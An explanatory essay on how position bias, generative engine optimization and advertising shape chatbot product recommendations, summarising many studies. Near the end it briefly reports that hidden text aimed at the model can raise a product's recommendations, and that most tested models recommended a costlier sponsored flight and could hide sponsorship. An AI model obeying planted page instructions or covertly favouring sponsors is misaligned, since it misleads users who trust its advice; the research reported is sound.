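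The models that Lin and colleagues tested had the opposite preference, and it grew stronger as the list got longer. The researchers gave several freely downloadable models between 5 and 160 options, only one of which was correct. In one task, the models had to choose a patient's diagnosis. The correct answer was equally likely to be anywhere in the list, but with 160 options, the models made between 46% and 81% of their choices from the first fifth. When the researchers moved the correct answer later in the list, the models found it less often. Padding the text with irrelevant sentences didn't cause a similar decline, so input length alone can't explain the drop.

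Lin and colleagues also tested the stronger model GPT-5.4 on the diagnoses. Its accuracy fell from 98.5% with 5 options to 77.5% with 160 and 49% with 640. A longer list makes the task harder even without position bias, so these figures don't show how much of the fall was due to order. They are still a reason for a shop to give a chatbot only part of its catalogue, though the shop then has to decide which cameras to leave out.

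### Questions with a right answer

Position bias is much weaker when the model can reliably find the right answer. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on the American law school entrance exam. GPT-5 answered 98.8% of 1,037 questions correctly with the answer choices in their original order and 98.7% with the choices shuffled. In *Maya a1* (2026), the model Gemma 4 31B sorted short texts into categories, and rotating the list of categories changed at most 2.4% of its answers.

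Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, tested models with the right answer to every question in first place, then in second, third and fourth. One small model's accuracy fell by 56.9 points when the answer moved from first place to second. For GPT-5.2, the accuracy gap between the best and worst places was 2.2 to 8.1 points in English, depending on the prompt, and 20.8 points in Chinese. The answer's position had almost no effect on DeepSeek-V3.2 when it wrote out long reasoning before answering.

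A model can favor certain positions in a list and still have stable accuracy when the options are reshuffled. Hu (2025), in *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation*, reshuffled the options five times on questions about films and found that accuracy hardly varied, except for the Llama models. But because each shuffle placed the correct answers at random, a model that always chose the second of four options would score about 25% every time. Two of the older models in the test, Falcon and Vicuna 1.5, did score about 25%, although they may have been guessing in some other way.

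Recommendations seldom have a single right answer, so a chatbot's good exam results may not carry over to them. Similarly, ballot order in California mattered most where party labels didn't help voters choose.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) describes games in which players try to pick the same option without communicating. Models often picked the first option on the assumption that another model would too, while people rarely picked it. Picking the first option might work as a convention in such a game, but being listed first is a poor reason for a chatbot to recommend a camera.

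### AI agents that shop

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop and had three models choose one of eight products displayed in two rows of four. They shuffled the products and randomly varied their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews to separate the effect of a product's position from its appeal. If position didn't matter, eight identical products would each get 12.5% of purchases, but the researchers' estimates imply a much less even split.

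| Model | Best place | Share | Worst place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column | 27% | Bottom row, first column | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column | 37% | Bottom row, third column | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column | 20% | Bottom row, second column | 6% |

With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, a seller whose product moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double its price without losing sales. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the seller could raise the price by about 17%.

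Position still affected the models' recommendations when a plain text list replaced the web page, with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favouring first place and Gemini 2.5 Flash favouring third. Telling the models to ignore position didn't help much. An update to Gemini shifted its bias from the bottom row to the top, so a shop that had arranged its page to offset the old bias would have made the new one worse.

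Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, gave 17 models two product pages in separate browser tabs. When the products had matched ratings or prices, order affected 13 of the models, most of which favoured the product they viewed second. Thirty people also each made 50 choices between products with unmatched ratings and prices. Order changed their choices by about 4 percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

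The models in both experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be less affected by listing order. But it would be risky to infer this from exam results, because a request for "a good camera" is much less specific than an exam question.

### People and AI agents choosing songs

In one experiment, most models showed less position bias than people. For *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models as 1,440 separate agents each, with different ages, countries and musical tastes. Each agent saw 48 song titles in its own random order and chose four songs whose lyrics it wanted to read. Most models chose about equally often from every place in the list, but Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini modestly preferred early titles.

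The people in the comparison took part in Music Lab, an experiment published in 2006, and they preferred early songs far more strongly than the models did. Hashemi and colleagues suggest that people lack the mental resources to consider all 48 songs, while a model receives every title at once. But the Music Lab participants listened to different songs and decided for themselves how many to try, so we can't tell from this comparison how large the difference would be on the same task.

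The models did respond to order when it carried information. In another part of the experiment, agents saw how many earlier agents had recommended each song. For 12 of the 13 models, choices differed more from those made independently when songs were listed from most to least recommended than when they were listed in random order with the same kind of counts.

If people are more sensitive to order than models, the second step may matter more for a chatbot. A model could weigh 48 cameras evenly, and a hurried user could still buy the first one it names. She also has a better reason to choose the first option than a voter reading a ballot does, because she asked for a recommendation.

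### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is for the program that supplies the list to shuffle it separately for each user before the model reads it. Every camera then has the same chance of being in the position the model tends to pick. This treats the sellers equally, but the recommendation each user gets still depends partly on luck.

The program can make each answer more stable by running the model on several shuffled lists and averaging the rankings. Averaging over every possible order would remove the effect of input order completely, but even five cameras have 120 orders, so researchers typically use only a few.

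Another method is to ask the model for the best option, remove that option from the list and ask again. Bito and colleagues compared such methods in their 2026 study, with the following results for Llama 3.2 3B and lists of 25 films.

| Method | Runs of the model per list | Pairs that change with input order | Lists with a relevant film in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank once | 1 | 18% | 56% |
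| Average three shuffled runs | 3 | 13% | 55% |
| Pick one, remove it, reshuffle the rest | 25 | 9% | 56% |
| Estimate the bias and correct for it | Up to 10, plus calibration | 44% | 59% |

The last method, STELLA, measures which list positions a model favours and then adjusts for them. It put the most relevant films near the top and gave films from every input position a fairly equal chance of reaching the top five. Yet when the input order changed, its rankings changed almost as much as if it had shuffled the films at random. Bito and colleagues conclude that equal average exposure doesn't make a model's preferences consistent. The same caution applies to the song experiment, since a model that chose its four songs at random would also choose equally often from every position.

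Selecting step by step can also reduce accuracy. In Bito and colleagues' 2025 study, the method raised the share of a person's favourites that reached the top five from 72% to 76% with 10 films, but lowered it from 78% to 72% with 10 books. A chatbot that names three options needs only three steps, which reduces the computation required. But one that names a single option gets no benefit from the later steps, because it makes its only choice while reading the full list.

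For very long lists, Lin and colleagues split the options into small groups, had the model pick a winner from each group, then had it compare the winners. With 160 options, both this method and combining answers from shuffled lists raised accuracy by roughly 20 points over reading the list once. Using groups of ten, the model would need 19 runs for 160 options: 16 for the first round, two for the second and one for the final.

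The program could avoid a list by asking the model to score each option separately, though the scores can tie. Du and Liu object that the model then has to process the same request again for every option and can't compare the options with one another. They rank job applicants, so each run would have to include the whole job advertisement.

Training a model to reduce position bias takes most of the work up front, and the trained model can then answer in one run. Du and Liu retrain a model to rank a whole list of applicants and change how it processes the positions of words in their CVs. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to make the model less sensitive to the order of the options. But a shop that only rents access to a chatbot usually can't alter its internal design, and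 would have to check for position bias again whenever the provider updated the model.

### What order the answer should have

Removing position bias makes the recommendation independent of the input order, but someone still has to decide the output order. Suppose a chatbot is comparing two cameras, Aster and Zephyr, and always prefers the one it reads first. If the program runs both orders and averages the results, each camera wins once and they tie. The chatbot must still name one before the other.

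Models' choices differ even when the options are not tied. When Allouah and colleagues shuffled the order of eight fitness watches, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit model 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. Some stapler brands got no sales. Since every product appeared in every position, these differences come from how each model rates the products.

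A random order works well when a chatbot names three similar cameras. The user can easily read all three, and each maker has an equal chance of coming first. But the chatbot should tell her that the order is random, because otherwise she may reasonably take the first camera as its top recommendation. If it does rate one camera above the others, a random order hides information she asked for.

Random *selection* is much worse, because if the chatbot drew three cameras from a catalogue of 45, every camera would appear in one answer out of 15 on average, including those that nobody should buy. The chatbot could draw only from cameras it rates about equally good, but then its ratings would determine which cameras enter the draw.

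Alphabetical order is of little use when a chatbot recommends only three cameras, since nobody needs help finding a name in so short a list. It also favours the same makers in every conversation. If the chatbot also chose the cameras alphabetically, every user would get the same three.

Sorting by the user's own criterion works better for a chatbot than for a shop with a fixed sort menu. A user can ask a chatbot for a washing machine that is cheap to repair even if no shop lets her sort by repair cost. But the chatbot may not have reliable data on repairs. If she also cares about noise, it has to weigh noise against repair cost, and she may never learn how it did so.

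Her criterion doesn't remove position bias either. When Allouah and colleagues told models to ignore position and prioritise price, the models became more sensitive to price, but position still affected what they bought. For a measurable criterion such as price, the chatbot could use ordinary software to sort the options, and the input order would then matter only for ties.

Many users won't state a criterion. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) reports that people's choices become less distinctive and less diverse when they use agents built on language models. A chatbot that gives everyone its general favourite could well have this effect. Instead, the chatbot could first ask the user what matters to her, or it could name three cameras and say which is cheapest, which is lightest and which is sharpest. The labels give her a reason to choose the second or third, so the order should matter less.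 A voice assistant that names only one camera can't offer labelled alternatives, so it must either ask her for a criterion or choose one itself.

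## How sellers and publishers compete for a place in chatbot answers

When someone asks for a good camera, a chatbot with web access usually searches for pages, writes an answer from them and cites a few as sources. A camera maker can edit its own page to make the chatbot more likely to find it, cite it or recommend the camera. This is called *generative engine optimization* (GEO), and it is similar to the search engine optimization that site owners use to climb Google's rankings.

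Sellers and publishers are competing for few places, and users rarely look beyond them. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 68,879 Google searches. About 1% of users who saw an AI summary clicked on one of its sources, while 15% of users who saw no summary clicked on an ordinary result.

### What the first results measured

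The name comes from *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023). For each question, the researchers gave the top five Google results to the model GPT-3.5 Turbo, which wrote an answer with citations. They had a language model rewrite one of the pages in one of nine ways, such as adding statistics or using a more authoritative tone. They reported gains in visibility of up to 40%.

Martinez (2026) explains the source of the 40% figure in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies. "Visibility" is the share of an answer's words credited to a page, with earlier words counting for more. Adding quotations raised a page's share from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative gain of about 41%. This doesn't mean that the page will get 40% more readers. Nor does it mean that a chatbot will find the page more often, because the rewritten page was always one of the five sources. The five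 shares add up to 100%, so when one page gains, the others together lose the same amount.

Later tests were less encouraging. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tried nine methods of rewriting pages in six areas, including retail products, video games and news, and measured how early the answer cited the rewritten page. Only three of the 54 combinations of method and area brought a statistically significant improvement with GPT-4o mini, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Adding statistics to pages on debate questions moved them down by 0.8 places on average.

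Moving a page to the top of the text the model reads worked much better than rewriting it. The move improved a retail product's place by 2.77 on average, compared with 0.36 for the best rewriting method. This is position bias as it affects sellers, and Puerto and colleagues conclude that ordinary search optimization still matters. But they moved the pages themselves, so they didn't test whether a site owner could get the same result.

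Rewriting seems to work better when it fixes a specific fault. Tian and colleagues built a system that finds the reason a chatbot doesn't cite a page, such as missing information or code the chatbot can't read, and changes only that. In a simulation, changing about 5% of the content raised the share of questions for which GPT-4.1 mini cited the page from 57% to 80%. A rival system that applied the same learned rules to every page lowered citation rates in five of ten topics. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Humanity's Last Choice* that such comparisons can mislead when one method is allowed to rewrite a whole page and another only to add a sentence.

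### Getting found

Most of these experiments start with the page already given to the model. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, also studied the step before that. For 90 days they put commercial questions to small models from the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, and collected 158,099 answers with 468,037 citations. Most of the questions were about home internet in the United States, and the rest about software for architecture and construction firms.

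GEO consultants often recommend adding a block of frequently asked questions. In the home internet data, pages with such a block had 18% more citations than those without, but widely cited websites also use these blocks more often. The advantage disappeared when Chen and Koudas compared pages on the same website. Pages did get more citations if their titles and paragraphs closely matched the questions people ask.

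Chen and Koudas then sent the questions to ChatGPT's model again and recorded which pages its searches returned. The model cited 44% of the pages its search ranked first and 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th. How often and how high a page appeared in these searches explained 32% of the variation in citations between pages of the same website, while the properties of the pages explained 2.8%.

The researchers conclude that most of the variation arises in retrieval, before the model writes the answer. Their measure explained 32% of the variation, which doesn't establish "most", but this figure may understate the role of retrieval because they recorded the searches after collecting the citations. The measure explained 42% of the variation in the last days of the collection, closest to when the searches were recorded, and only 14% in the first two weeks.

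Another experiment suggests that retrieval matters. In *Predicting What Answer Engines Cite*, Bajemon and Rochet (2026), who work for a GEO company, gave the same five sources to as many as ten engines. The engines largely agreed on which sources to use, with an average rank correlation of 0.70, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

Site owners have little control over which pages ChatGPT retrieves. ChatGPT turns each question into about four searches and words them differently each time. Of the pages it retrieved, 97% were missing from Google's top 50 for the same searches, although about half came from websites that did appear there. A high Google ranking is therefore a less reliable way into ChatGPT's answers than Puerto and colleagues' result suggests.

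Retrieval also varies from one conversation to the next. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT each of 80 questions 20 times. With two versions of the model, 41% and 45% of the pages it considered turned up in only one of the 20 runs. Pages that turned up more often were also more likely to be cited. Which pages are cited therefore seems to depend partly on chance, though nobody has set the odds and they are much better for some pages than for others.

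### Identical products, different words

In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) put up web pages for 80 fictional brands. Each brand had six versions of one product, with the same specifications and almost the same price. They kept the original description and reviews for one version and rewrote each of the others using a different generative engine optimization (GEO) method. If wording made no difference, each version would come first about 17% of the time. One method's version came first for 76% of brands on ChatGPT, 68% on Grok and 66% on Gemini.

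That method repeatedly has a model rank the products and then revises the text. In this experiment, it had also learned from ChatGPT's rankings. It did badly with Claude, which received the text directly rather than through the web. Claude ranked the original version first for 45% of brands and the winning method's version last on average. Text written to rank well with one chatbot can therefore lower a seller's ranking with another.

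Shuffling the links didn't remove the advantage. On ChatGPT, with prices equal, the method won for 74% of brands when the links were in one fixed order, 94% in the reverse order and 83% in random order. Randomizing the order averages out the effect of position but leaves the effect of wording.

Brand names also affect how chatbots rank products. Chen and Koudas gave models profiles of five products, assigned the brand names at random, and told the models that the names carried no information. ChatGPT's model put the same profile in its top three 80% of the time under one name and 39% under another. For Gemini's model, the gap was 18 percentage points. This is close to a direct test of neutrality in procedure between brands, and both models fail it, because swapping two names should only have swapped their places in the ranking. The instructions had ruled out treating a famous name as evidence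 of quality, which it can be in other settings.

A little-known seller may not get cited even after improving its page. Tian and colleagues added missing details to a university's page about its machine learning course, but the model still cited the course platform Coursera instead.

### How a neutral rule stops being neutral

A planner's rule may favour nobody when she adopts it. But the owners can change their options, so if the rule stays the same, they have a reason to learn what it rewards.

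Suppose two cameras, Aster and Zephyr, are equally good, and a chatbot names each first half the time. Their makers then start spending money on GEO, and each camera's chance of being named first becomes its maker's share of their combined spending. If first place is worth £1,000 a month to each maker, a maker whose rival spends £250 a month does best by spending £250 too. Each camera still comes first half the time, but the makers now spend a total of £500 a month on rewriting web pages.

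Now suppose that first place is worth £2,000 to Aster's maker, which earns more on each camera. If Aster's maker spends *a* and Zephyr's spends *z*, their expected profits are

2,000*a*/(*a* + *z*) − *a* and 1,000*z*/(*a* + *z*) − *z*.

Neither maker can do better by changing only its own spending when *a* is about £444 and *z* is about £222. Aster then comes first two-thirds of the time, although neither the cameras nor the chatbot's rule has changed. Even Aster's maker would prefer a coin toss, which would earn it £1,000 on average instead of £889. Zephyr's maker would earn £500 on average instead of £111.

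Real rankings depend on more than spending, but Puerto and colleagues found a similar pattern. When they applied the same method to more of the competing pages, the average gain per page shrank, and it approached zero when every page used the method.

Some of this effort helps users. A maker who learns that chatbots cite pages that answer people's questions may write such a page. Martinez proposes four tests to separate useful editing from manipulation: the facts stay true, the evidence is genuine, the page contains no hidden instructions to the model, and the seller discloses its commercial interest. Researchers have shown that text aimed at the model instead of the reader can make commercial chatbots recommend a product more often. Chatbot companies can defend against this by treating a page's contents as information, never as commands, and by comparing independent sources. But Martinez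 notes that a strict filter may also penalise small publishers who are only describing their products.

### Which orders are hardest to exploit

When a chatbot lists options in uniformly random order, sellers whose products are already included have no reason to edit their pages to move up. They will instead compete to be included, or to be included several times. If a chatbot picks three cameras on merit and lists them in random order, generative engine optimization (GEO) can still affect which three it picks, but not which comes first.

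A business can move up an alphabetical list by changing its name, as the Chicago plumbers found. But customers can at least see the change, and an established brand would lose a lot by renaming itself.

Ordering products by the user's criterion, such as price, can give sellers better incentives, but the chatbot often has to get the data from those sellers. One method in Kong and colleagues' experiment added statistics to product descriptions and was allowed to use hypothetical ones. An automated check found unsupported numbers in all 80 of its descriptions, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention". A chatbot that relied on this figure would recommend the product to buyers who had asked for good heat retention.

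When Kong and colleagues moved the descriptions that failed the check below the rest, that method's share of first places on ChatGPT fell from 7.5% to zero. They could check the descriptions because they had written the true specifications themselves. A chatbot asked about repair costs would need figures from someone other than the maker, such as a testing laboratory.

Ranking by merit leaves the most room for manipulation, because merit has many parts and the chatbot has to judge them from text that sellers write. It also gives sellers the strongest reason to improve their products. Which effect is larger depends on whether a better camera or a better description costs less to produce, and the description usually does. A lottery weighted by merit would help somewhat, because sellers would gain less from small distortions.

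A chatbot company could also keep its rule secret or change it often. Citations already shift quickly. In Chen and Koudas' data, ChatGPT's citation counts from fortnights two weeks apart shared 40% of their within-website variation, while those from fortnights ten weeks apart shared 14%. Frequent changes make any one trick less valuable, but they favour companies that can afford to check their standing every day. Secrecy conflicts with the aim of the European rules that require platforms to disclose their main ranking criteria.

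### Paying for a place

Sellers can also buy a place openly. When OpenAI announced advertising in ChatGPT in January 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*. OpenAI says it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user, which amounts to ranking by merit. But the promise does not specify how ChatGPT should weigh a camera's price against its sharpness.

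ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that the programme covers 89 countries and was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August. Ads first appeared below answers. In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced a larger visual format. Schoon's *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (2026) reports a test of ads that appear while ChatGPT processes a request.

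OpenAI says it selects ads in a separate system from the one that writes answers. According to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026), a language model interprets the conversation and nominates ads, which then compete in an auction. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) calls it a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. In the usual version, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to stay ahead. Suppose Aster bids $4 a click with a relevance of 0.5, and Zephyr bids $3 with a relevance of 0.8. Zephyr wins with a score of 2.4 to Aster's 2 and pays $2.50 a click. The order of the ads therefore depends partly on money and partly on OpenAI's judgment of relevance.

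Google shows ads in the AI summaries above its search results. Early in 2026, its AI chief, Demis Hassabis, said there were no plans for ads in the Gemini chatbot, and Anthropic said it would keep Claude free of them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI tests ads for ChatGPT users on Free and Go plans*.

Separate systems make OpenAI's promise more credible, but outsiders can't inspect them. Hindustan Times' *Last resort to reality* pointed out in January that nobody had independently verified the company's claims. One way to verify them would be to pause the campaigns of randomly chosen advertisers and see whether ChatGPT recommended their products less often. Even if it didn't, a user who reads a recommendation for one product above an ad for another may still buy the advertised one.

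Independent researchers have tested what models do when told to favour a sponsor. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) recounts an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which, after the operator gently nudged them, most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much. *Ads for Agents* (2026) cites evidence that models with such instructions can hide the sponsorship, and that users often miss ads in chatbot answers even when the answer discloses them. These experiments show that many models would follow such instructions, but not that any company gives its chatbot such instructions.

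Honest labels may also discourage sellers from buying ads. *Ads for Agents* notes that AI agents are less likely to choose an item marked "Sponsored". This gives sellers a reason to prefer GEO, which needs no label.

Users can partly protect themselves by asking for a table. In *Just Ask for a Table*, a short request for one cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. A table presumably helps because it puts the more expensive flight next to the cheaper one, but only users who think of comparing prices are likely to ask for it.
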